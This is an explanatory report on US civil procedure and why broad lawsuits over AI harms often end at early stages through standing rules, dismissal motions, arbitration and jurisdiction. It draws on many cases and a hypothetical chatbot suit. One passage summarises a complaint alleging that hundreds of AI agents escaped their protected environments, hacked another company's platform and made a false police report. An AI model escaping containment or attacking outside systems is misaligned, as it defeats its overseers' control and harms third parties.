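# Why most lawsuits alleging broad AI harms fail at early stages

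## How a civil lawsuit works and the points at which it can end

Since consumer chatbots arrived, many people in the United States have sued artificial-intelligence companies that they believe wronged them. Some of these lawsuits concern one person's injury or one firm's property. In others, the plaintiffs (the people suing) allege harm to every user of a product, to the general public or to people the technology has yet to affect, and some ask a judge to change how the whole industry works. Here, a lawsuit is "broad" if its alleged harm falls on many people, lies mostly in the future, or calls for an industry-wide remedy.

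Many broad suits end before either side has handed over any documents. Courts hardly ever decide that early whether the technology is harmful, because American civil procedure puts several other questions first. Someone who sees only the headline may therefore wrongly conclude that a court found the technology harmless.

### One suit from complaint to appeal

Suppose that Ellen Marsh of Toledo, Ohio, asks a chatbot called Parley about her blood thinner and gets the reply that she can safely stop taking it. She stops, and three weeks later she has a stroke. She sues the chatbot's maker, Parley Inc., based in San Francisco. (Marsh and Parley are both invented.) She wants money for the stroke. She also alleges that the chatbot gives millions of Americans bad medical information and that public health will suffer for years, and she asks a judge to order it offline until outside experts have certified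 it.

Her lawyer opens the case by filing a complaint. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022), which govern federal trial courts, require it to contain only the grounds for the court's power over the case, a short statement of the claim, and the remedy she wants. Parley Inc. then normally has 21 days to respond. It can answer the allegations one by one, or first file a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the case based on the complaint alone.

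At this point, the judge considers only the complaint, any documents attached or central to it (such as the chat log), and facts that nobody could seriously dispute, such as public records. The judge also assumes that the facts Marsh alleges are true. If she alleges that Parley Inc. knew its chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines, the judge accepts that, even if the company has extensive test results that suggest otherwise, because it can't present them yet. A dismissal is therefore a ruling that Marsh would have no case in this court even if everything had happened as she describes. The judge has not found that the chatbot was safe or that its advice did not cause the stroke.

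A refusal to dismiss does not decide who should win either. In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman in Texas let Elon Musk's companies X and xAI proceed with a suit accusing Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025), Pittman warned against reading the order as a judgment on the merits and left factual disputes for later.

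If Marsh's case survives, it enters discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify. Her lawyers can demand Parley Inc.'s safety tests and internal emails, and can question its engineers under oath. The company can demand her medical records. The judge's main role is to settle disputes over who must produce what. Discovery is slow and expensive, and it is often the first time an outsider sees what a company knew about its product. An early dismissal is therefore very valuable to a defendant.

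After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge looks at the evidence, including emails, sworn testimony and expert reports, so Marsh can no longer rely on her allegations alone. The judge decides whether the two sides have a genuine dispute about a fact that matters, one that a reasonable jury could resolve in favor of either side, but does not decide which witnesses to believe. If there is such a dispute, the case goes to trial.

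Musk's separate suit against OpenAI, which he helped found, went through these last stages in 2026. He claimed that the company had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave it $38 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge thought the evidence was unclear and pointed to internal communications from 2017 involving co-founder Greg Brockman. Because unclear evidence is a reason to hold a trial, the case went to a jury, which ruled against Musk in May.

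At trial, a jury usually decides the facts in a claim for money, and Marsh must show that her version is more likely true than not. A judge would decide her request to take the chatbot offline, because judges traditionally handle requests for injunctions, which are orders to do or stop something. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges review the record for errors and hear no new witnesses. When reviewing a dismissal, they read the complaint afresh and again assume that its facts are true. Marsh can appeal a final dismissal at once, but if Parley Inc. loses its motion to dismiss, it must usually wait until the whole case is over to appeal. The parties can also settle at any point, in which case no court rules on what the chatbot did.

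### Two kinds of dismissal, and second chances

Rule 12(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists seven defenses that a defendant can raise by motion. Two of them account for many of the outcomes in broad suits.

Rule 12(b)(1) covers cases the court has no power to hear. The usual problem in a broad suit is standing, the requirement that the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Marsh may well lack standing to demand that the chatbot be shut down for the sake of public health, since most of the harm she describes would happen to other people. Rule 12(b)(6) covers cases the court can hear but in which the plaintiff has stated no claim the law recognizes, or too few facts to make one plausible. Marsh's stroke is an injury of her own, so the company would challenge that part of her suit under 12(b)(6), perhaps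 by arguing that a chatbot's maker owes its users no legal duty over medical answers.

On a 12(b)(1) motion, the defendant may dispute the facts on which the court's power depends, and the judge may then look at evidence from outside the complaint, which is an exception to the rule that alleged facts count as true. A court without power over a case cannot decide who was right, so after a 12(b)(1) dismissal Marsh could try again in a court that does have power. A final dismissal under 12(b)(6) normally counts as a judgment against her and prevents her from suing Parley Inc. again over the same events.

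A judge can grant a 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss even when the plaintiff has suffered real harm. *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 a federal judge dismissed antitrust suits over Google's AI search features by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media. *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) noted that the judge accepted that publishers were suffering, but federal antitrust law did not cover the kind of harm they complained of.

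A dismissal reported in a headline can also be temporary. Judges often dismiss a complaint with leave to amend, which is permission to rewrite and refile it. In *Marquez v. Adobe, Inc* (2026), a class action over subscription practices, the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Adobe's motion but let the plaintiffs try again. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, reported in 2011 that dismissals with leave to amend had become more common after the Supreme Court tightened the pleading rules in 2009. A dismissal "with prejudice", by contrast, is final in the court that issued it, and only an appeal can undo it.

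xAI went through both in a case against OpenAI over trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the complaint in February 2026 and the rewritten version in June, this time with prejudice, because she thought it "futile" for xAI to continue, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The gap in the complaint was a specific one. As Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains, xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees.

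A judge can also dismiss part of a case and let the rest proceed. In November 2026 a magistrate judge in California did this in a suit by customers who say Anthropic misled them about how much use they would get from the most expensive versions of its chatbot Claude. The judge let the rest of the suit proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. A judge might well do the same in Marsh's case, dismissing the shutdown demand but keeping the claim for her stroke.

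### Federal court or state court

The United States has federal and state courts, and a plaintiff can often choose between them. Federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law, and cases under state law if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Marsh lives in Ohio and Parley Inc. is based in California, so she can sue in federal court. She could also sue in a California state court, which hears almost any kind of claim.

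State court has some advantages for a plaintiff with a broad complaint. The federal standing requirement comes from the part of the US Constitution that limits federal judges, so it does not bind state judges. They follow their own states' rules, some of which are looser. The early test of a complaint can also differ. In California, the equivalent of a motion to dismiss is the demurrer. The judge still assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they add up to a legal claim, but applies California's pleading rules instead of the federal plausibility standard. Most claims for personal injury rest on state law, which a state's highest court can extend to a new technology. A federal judge hearing the same claim has to predict what the state court would do, and many are reluctant to predict that it would expand the law in a new way.

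Defendants can sometimes move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal. A company sued in its home state by one person from another state usually cannot do this. But under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a company can generally remove a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for a large group, if the group has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member comes from a different state than the company. The gaming platform Roblox used this law to remove the class action that became *Murphy v. Roblox Corporation* (2026) in the US District Court for the Southern District of California. So if Marsh widened her suit to cover every Parley user, she would also give the company a way to move it to federal court. If a federal judge decides after removal that the plaintiffs lack standing, the judge normally sends the case back to state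 court, and the company has only delayed the suit.

### Exits that have nothing to do with the harm

A case can also end, or leave court, for reasons unrelated to what the AI system did. One is a lack of personal jurisdiction, which is a court's authority over a particular defendant. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), writing about antitrust suits against technology companies, describes two kinds. Courts have general jurisdiction over a company where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business, and people can sue it there over anything. Elsewhere, a court needs specific jurisdiction, which depends on a connection between the state and the conduct at issue. Marsh can sue Parley Inc. in California, and probably in Ohio too if it sold subscriptions there. But suppose the chatbot ran on a model that a foreign laboratory had put online for anyone to download. If Marsh sued the laboratory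 in Ohio, and it had never done business in the state or aimed anything at people there, the court might have to dismiss her claim against it. She could then sue elsewhere, if another court had jurisdiction and she could afford it.

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a defendant may argue that a federal statute leaves no room for the plaintiff's state-law claim. This argument, called federal preemption, can be raised in state or federal court. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* describes Microsoft raising it in a Washington state court against students who accuse the company of collecting their data through school software. That case is about privacy and does not involve AI, but the same argument can be made in any field in which Congress has legislated. If it succeeds, the plaintiff cannot save the claim by moving to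 another court.

A lawsuit can leave court early if the plaintiff agreed to arbitration, as most chatbot users have, generally without reading the terms. Many companies' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These terms often forbid class actions too, and the Supreme Court has upheld that combination since 2011. A broad suit is unlikely to survive it, because each user must bring a separate claim, usually in private, over a sum that may not be worth the trouble. People who never signed up for the service usually haven't agreed to arbitrate and can still go to court.

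A judge deciding a motion to compel arbitration asks only whether a valid arbitration agreement exists and whether it covers the dispute, a test the federal court in *DZ Reserve v. Meta* (2025) took from earlier cases. Companies sometimes lose on the first question. Devin Rose, who subscribed to xAI's SuperGrok chatbot service, sued over automatic renewals at $30 a month, and xAI argued that he had accepted arbitration when he opened his free account. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise refused to compel arbitration in October 2026 because the sign-up page had not given reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Two months earlier, a San Francisco judge had sent an advertiser's antitrust claims against Google to arbitration, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge grants motion to compel arbitration in Google antitrust suit* (2026).

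Even a failed motion to compel arbitration can delay a case for a long time. The company can appeal the denial immediately, unlike most early rulings, and since a 2023 Supreme Court decision the trial court must pause the case during the appeal. In *Murphy v. Roblox*, which has a 2023 docket number, the judge was still ruling on arbitration in May 2026, when Roblox lost on the issue.

A company sometimes tries to enforce an arbitration clause in a contract it did not sign. The doctrine of equitable estoppel allows this. Roughly, it prevents a plaintiff whose claims depend on a contract from avoiding the arbitration clause just because the defendant is not a party to the contract. The software company Amplitude won on this ground in a privacy case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge sent the plaintiffs to arbitration even though he or she had already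 found that they had standing.

Microsoft attempted something similar in an antitrust suit by ChatGPT subscribers. Eleven of them filed *Bryant v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) in October on behalf of everyone who had bought a subscription since ChatGPT launched. They alleged that Microsoft had used an exclusive contract to control OpenAI's supply of computing power, and had restricted that supply while it prepared its own rival chatbot, Copilot. As their best evidence, they alleged that when Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google in June 2025, OpenAI's prices per token (the unit of text by which software developers pay) immediately fell by 80%. They sought triple damages under federal and California antitrust law, an end to the exclusivity terms, and possibly the separation of Microsoft's consumer AI business from the rest of the company.

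Microsoft answered in December with two motions. It argued that the subscribers were trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's user terms, as Riley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*, and that their case was devoid of fact and economic sense. At a hearing in April 2026, which Miller (2026) covered in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, it called their injury indirect and speculative. Facts in the complaint gave this argument some support. The 80% cut was in the price that developers paid, while one named plaintiff had subscribed continuously since February 2023 and was still paying $20 a month when she sued. But the complaint also alleged that, with more computing power, OpenAI would have given subscribers a faster and better product for the same money.

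Judge P. Casey Pitts had questioned the arbitration argument at the hearing, and in September 2026 he rejected it, which allowed the subscribers to sue in court. But he also dismissed the antitrust claim at the center of their suit, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. He did so without deciding whether Microsoft had deprived OpenAI of computing power.

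## What makes an AI-harm suit broad, and how often such suits fail

Ellen Marsh's hypothetical suit against Parley Inc. combines a narrow claim for her stroke with a broad demand to shut the chatbot down. It therefore makes sense to judge breadth claim by claim, looking separately at the number of victims, the timing of the harm and the reach of the remedy.

Each feature creates a different difficulty in court. If the harm falls on millions of people, a plaintiff may struggle to show that it affected her in particular. If the harm is in the future, she is asking a judge to act on a probability, while most injury law deals with past harm. If the remedy would bind a whole industry, the judge has to write rules for companies that may have behaved quite differently.

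### Four claims from 2026

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often phrased as spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September. They allege that the company misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

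On October 14 the attorneys general of eight states announced suits against OpenAI, and many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta had recently settled. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. State law usually lets an attorney general sue over deceptive business practices without having lost anything personally, so a state can sue on the public's behalf where a private plaintiff could not.

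In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under a California statute that lets courts forbid unfair business practices. The groups want to halt further development of the companies' AI models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by describing hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaping OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacking another company's platform. It also mentions a false report to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian government health database. But neither the police nor the Australian government is a plaintiff, and the catastrophe the groups most want to prevent has not happened.

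| Plaintiff | Alleged victims | Timing of the harm | Companies a win would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida pastor | One man | Past | One |
| ChatGPT users | Possibly millions of users | Past and present | One |
| Eight attorneys general | Residents of eight states | Past and present | One |
| Four advocacy groups | The general public | Mostly future | Five |

The pastor's claim is narrow. The next two are broad only because of the number of people affected, and the advocacy groups' suit is broad in every respect.

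### What 559 federal opinions contain

Until recently, courts rarely let claims over injuries from algorithms past the early stages, according to Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026). Judges relied on free-speech protections, on Section 230 (a 1996 statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content), or on the view that an algorithm is not a "product". Henson thinks this is now changing. She bases her assessment on leading cases and does not count how many claims failed. Several of those cases are narrow. One concerns a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly promoted to her.

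In July 2026, Yu and Hutson published a more systematic study, *Visible to the Court*, with two colleagues at the University of Washington. They analyzed 559 federal court opinions, which are judges' written explanations of their rulings, from 2006 to 2026. They searched the government's online archive for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and kept opinions in which a search term appeared in the first ten pages, which left 727. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

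The team identified seven topics by hand from five random batches of ten opinions, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. To check the model's work, two people classified 50 of the opinions. Agreement on topics was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share without AI use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in court | 217 | 38.8% | – |
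| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The largest group, with 217 opinions, is mostly about people who submitted AI-generated documents to a court, not about harm from AI products.

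Yu and Hutson calculate the topic shares in their summary table from 469 opinions instead of 559, which raises harmful conduct from 6.8% to 8.1%. The missing 90 opinions all concern AI use in court, where the table's percentage works out to 127 opinions but the text gives 217. The other six topics total 342 opinions either way, so the discrepancy does not affect their counts.

Even the 38 opinions on harmful conduct cover different kinds of disputes. In one case, the plaintiffs accused a railway of relying on automated monitoring of its tracks instead of physical safety measures such as fencing. In another, a company complained that a customer had used its AI service without paying. Broad suits could fall under several of the topics, and the closest thing to a count of them is the 37 class actions, most of which relied on consumer-protection statutes.

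Some of the broadest harms hardly appear in lawsuits. The researchers started from the legal scholar Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems, which includes safety certification and the loss of jobs to automation. They found no litigation on certification and no significant number of cases on lost jobs.

Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Safety and reliability failures made up 26% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up 8.5%, but neither group had a corresponding category among the opinions. Discrimination accounted for about 15% of incidents but less than 5% of opinions. Intellectual property accounted for 29% of opinions but only two incidents. (These shares of opinions use the base of 469.) They conclude that federal cases depend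 less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognizes.

That is probably right, but the 26% figure is easy to misread because the database groups incidents by what went wrong, while lawyers group cases by legal claim. If a warehouse robot's software fails and the robot breaks a worker's arm, the incident is a safety failure, but the lawsuit is a negligence case, which would count as harmful conduct. Some safety failures therefore reach court under a different category. Others were near misses, and negligence law generally allows no claim until someone has been hurt.

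Yu and Hutson also write that hurdles such as standing and arbitration "often" disposed of claims before a court could consider the harm. Their examples include *Force v. Facebook*, in which an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. But they do not tally the outcomes, so readers cannot tell what share of cases "often" refers to.

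### The missing dismissal rate

No published count appears to show what share of broad AI suits end on a motion to dismiss. The best place to look would be the litigation database at George Washington University's law school. In *DAIL*, Fattah, Qu and colleagues follow cases from the complaint onward, even if no judge publishes a decision. The database held about 260 cases in March 2026, according to Dempsey's *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026), but its compilers give no totals by outcome.

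Other trackers also lack failure rates. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) sorts 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions by court, year and issue, but does not report how many failed. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* counts 21 federal trial-court decisions involving AI in 2020 and 184 in 2024, but these counts don't show who won.

The closest figure to a dismissal rate comes from lawsuits by investors who say companies misled them about AI. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) found nine rulings on motions to dismiss in suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Defendants won at least part of the motion in all nine.

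The nine out of nine figure includes partial wins for defendants, which leave the suit alive. In a case against General Motors, the judge dismissed a claim over the statement that its self-driving cars were "safer than a human driver" but let investors proceed with one over an executive's remark that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". The lawyers concluded that AI suits were no more likely than average to survive. These investors also say they lost money on their shares, a much more concrete injury than most broad suits allege.

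Partial dismissals also make some cases hard to classify. In August 2026, a judge dismissed two of The New York Times's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one for trademark dilution, but left its main copyright claim in place, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A researcher counting suits with any dismissed claim would include this case, but one counting only suits that ended in dismissal would not.

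Copyright suits over AI have generally held up well so far. Authors and record companies can point to particular works that they own, which most people worried about AI cannot do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), since updated, shows 46 copyright suits filed in the United States by the end of June 2025. The plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped three, and the other 43 were pending, though some were only weeks old and a pending suit has not necessarily passed any test in court. The site's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) shows 139 by the end of August 2026.

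Figures for class actions on all subjects offer a rough baseline. *Class Action Litigation Report 2026* (Masarek and Hopkins, 2026) sorts about 33,000 outcomes of federal class actions that ended between 2023 and 2025. It classes 63% as likely settlements, 3% as contested dismissals, 7% as other dismissals, and 2% as defendants' wins on the written pleadings. Even if every outcome in the last three groups followed a defendant's motion, they would make up about 13% of the total.

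So claiming to represent thousands of people does not usually cause a suit to fail, but the comparison is imperfect. Settlements are often private, so "likely settlement" is partly a guess, and some of those plaintiffs may have just given up. Many class actions also involve debt collection, data breaches or websites that blind people cannot use. Statutes define fairly precisely what a company must not do in debt collection and disability access, but no comparable statute covers most of the harms in broad AI suits.

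*The New Pro Se* (2026) compares outcomes for complaints that people without lawyers apparently wrote with AI and complaints they wrote without it. Those suits can be about anything, from evictions to police conduct, so their dismissal rates are not evidence of how often suits against AI companies fail.

### Why published opinions are a skewed sample

Dismissals in published opinions are also an unreliable measure of how often such suits fail, because many disputes never produce an opinion. A company has most reason to settle the claims it expects to lose. In January 2026, for example, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle multiple suits by families of children who had died by suicide or suffered other harm (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Leaving such cases out of the count makes plaintiffs' prospects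 look worse than they are.

The failure rate among filed suits will understate how hard it is to get a remedy if the weakest claims never reach a court. Injury lawyers in the United States usually get paid only if they win, so they turn down cases that look weak or too small to be worth the cost. A person may also never learn that an AI system was involved in rejecting their job application.

The 559 federal opinions also exclude cases in state court, where many of the most serious injury claims are. By July 2026, California's courts had about two dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT led people to kill or harm themselves, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. State cases are also harder to study. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026)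 describes information on them as fragmented, and many rulings on access to evidence as buried in poorly indexed interim orders.

Timing may distort estimates of how often these suits fail more than anything else does. Robert Brauneis, who started the George Washington University database, said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023) that anyone who waits for published decisions might be a year or two behind. The delay also differs between suits that succeed and suits that fail. Half of the class actions that Masarek and Hopkins studied ended within about five months, but the median class settlement took more than two and a half years and the median trial almost four. A weak suit filed against an AI company in 2025 may already have failed, while a strong one filed the same day may not reach a jury until 2029.

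## Standing: who is injured enough to sue

In federal court, the plaintiff in a broad suit must show standing before a judge will consider anything else. The Supreme Court requires her to show it separately for each remedy she wants. Ellen Marsh's stroke gives her standing to seek money, but not automatically to demand that Parley Inc. take its chatbot away from everyone else.

### The three requirements

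The rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Members of a conservation group objected to American support for building projects abroad that they said threatened endangered animals. Two of them had travelled to the animals' habitats and hoped to go back some day, but neither had made any plans, and the Court held that this was not enough. A plaintiff has to show:

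1. Injury in fact: harm that is concrete, particular to her, and actual or imminent.
2. Traceability: the harm results from what the defendant did, and not from the independent choices of someone who isn't in court.
3. Redressability: a ruling in her favor would probably repair or reduce the harm.

Most of the later fights have been over the word "imminent" and the word "concrete".

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the main case on imminence. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and found that theirs depended on five things all happening, beginning with the government deciding to target their contacts. The plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, such as flying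 overseas to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. By that logic, someone who spends money to protect herself from a speculative AI harm still has no injury that lets her sue.

The Court has also used a less demanding test. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it accepted either a certainly impending injury or a "substantial risk" of one, though it has never specified what probability counts as substantial.

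*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concern the requirement that an injury be concrete. In *Spokeo*, a man sued a people-search website for publishing a profile that got basic facts about him wrong. The Court held that a company can break a federal statute without causing anyone a concrete injury, which limits Congress's power to create standing by statute. In *TransUnion*, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had standing, because the harm resembled defamation, which courts have recognized for centuries, but that those whose files had stayed inside the company lacked standing to claim damages for the error.

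*TransUnion* also held that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but cannot, by itself, support a claim for damages. People suing only over the risk of future harm from advanced AI must therefore ask a judge to order the company to change its conduct, rather than seek a modest sum and let the company decide what to change. This makes their suits look more ambitious and gives the judge another reason to hesitate.

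### What a tool could do and what it did

These rules quickly become an obstacle for privacy suits over AI assistants. In *Thele v. Google*, two users alleged that Google had switched on its AI system Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it had previously asked people to opt in. They claimed that Gemini "could have" gleaned financial, medical and employment information from their messages. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the suit in July 2026 and gave them 21 days to amend it. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her as saying that the users had not observed Gemini using their data, for example in targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions.

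Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases, thinks courts could widely apply the principle that a plaintiff must allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. That is a reasonable reading of *TransUnion*, though one trial judge's ruling does not bind others.

Google's users mostly don't know which messages Gemini processed, although Google does. They could find out in discovery, but that normally begins only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. Judges can allow jurisdictional discovery earlier, limited to evidence that bears on the court's power over the case, but they don't have to and often refuse.

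Wise also refused to let the users seek an injunction, because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". This seems right for the two users who sued, but the same reasoning would not defeat every plaintiff. Suppose Marsh has never had a Google account but emails her medical records to a brother who uses Gmail. She cannot change his settings, and if Gemini reads the message, she loses as much privacy as he does. She would still have to allege that Gemini read it.

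### Two news publishers and two judges

In February 2024, Raw Story Media and its sister company AlterNet sued OpenAI in federal court in New York, and another news publisher, The Intercept, filed a separate suit there. Both complaints relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing an article's title, author and copyright notice in a way likely to help someone infringe the copyright. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had removed this information from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT on them. OpenAI argued in both cases that this had not injured anyone.

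In *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon agreed with OpenAI and dismissed the whole complaint. Two weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff let part of The Intercept's suit go ahead. He explained why in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that his opinion doesn't mention hers.

Rakoff and McMahon disagreed mainly about which old legal harm the new one resembles. Rakoff compared it to copyright infringement. He regarded the DMCA as adding a right to the property rights authors already have, so interfering with that right injures their property even if nobody else ever sees the result. McMahon thought the comparison failed because the statute does not prohibit copying an article if the author's name and other details stay attached. Other parts of copyright law cover that copying. She thought Congress meant to prevent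 fraud and misinformation. On that view, an article without its byline in OpenAI's training data is much like the credit files that TransUnion never sent to anyone outside the company.

The publishers also presented different facts. Rakoff had already let The Intercept make its complaint more specific, and the new version included three passages from its articles that a data scientist had got ChatGPT to reproduce. Raw Story had no such examples, only statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version of ChatGPT. McMahon therefore thought the current version was unlikely to copy one of Raw Story's articles, given how much other text it was trained on, and refused to let Raw Story seek an injunction.

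Rakoff's reasoning on standing did not depend on the three passages. He relied on them later in his opinion, when he considered whether OpenAI had reason to know that removing the information would lead to infringement. If he had been assigned Raw Story's complaint, he might well have found standing there too.

McMahon also said that the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying for it, and that the statute did not address this harm. Many plaintiffs in broad suits similarly object to something large but sue over something smaller that the law covers, and a judge who notices the difference may be unsympathetic.

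Raw Story then tried to fix its complaint by adding details about how OpenAI had put its articles into training sets, but McMahon refused to allow this in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025). The publishers appealed, asking the court to find a sufficient injury or, failing that, to allow jurisdictional discovery into whether OpenAI had passed their articles to anyone, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*.

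On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, vacated the dismissal for lack of standing (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the two-to-one majority that OpenAI allegedly made unauthorized copies of the articles in removing the information, and that unauthorized copying is a traditional injury. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the bylines on (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*).

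Jacobs had a point, since the copying would have happened either way. The majority's approach also let it avoid deciding whether removing a byline is an injury in itself, the question on which McMahon and Rakoff had disagreed, so that issue remains open. Whitford (2026), in *US appeals court considers link between stripping, copying in AI training*, had reported from the March hearing that the judges seemed inclined to avoid that question. The ruling was a major legal victory, as Raw Story (2026) called it, but it only allows the publishers to rewrite their complaint, almost three years after they sued.

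### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI over harms that mostly had not happened yet, whereas a publisher can at least describe what happened to its articles. He represented himself and asked a federal court in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed it had adopted "comprehensive safety measures". He brought five claims under state law, including public nuisance and defective design. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a first-person essay that is apparently Hunt's, describes two years of unsuccessful work with state legislators to set up an Office of AI Safety.

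In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), a federal district judge in Hawaii dismissed a complaint that described threats to the state's professional jobs, tourism, infrastructure, language and democratic processes. The judge quoted eight passages describing these threats, emphasizing the words "could", "may", "might" and "potential", and found them all too speculative to meet *Clapper*'s "certainly impending" standard. The judge did not discuss whether any of the threats might amount to a "substantial risk", which is probably the better test for a suit of this kind, although Hunt would very likely have failed it too.

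Hunt also had to show that the threats affected him "in a personal and individual way". Otherwise he had only what courts call a generalized grievance, which is an objection that a plaintiff shares with the public at large and that amounts to a disagreement over policy. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy set him apart from other residents. The judge replied that expertise does not give anyone a personal stake. In one of the precedents, *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), a computer specialist lost for the same reason when he tried to challenge the US military's capacity to launch nuclear missiles on a computerized warning.

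The judge also held that the order Hunt wanted would not solve the problem, because other companies with comparable AI systems could still operate in Hawaii. The judge noted that OpenAI "does not appear to dispute" that AI carries some risks, but this didn't help Hunt. The judge also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 California ruling in which the judge reminded plaintiffs who had complained of AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

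The court let Hunt refile every claim except one, which rested on a doctrine that binds only the state government. He filed a new complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an injunction. OpenAI responded that potential future harms to Hawaii were not injuries and that stopping one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, 2025, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*).

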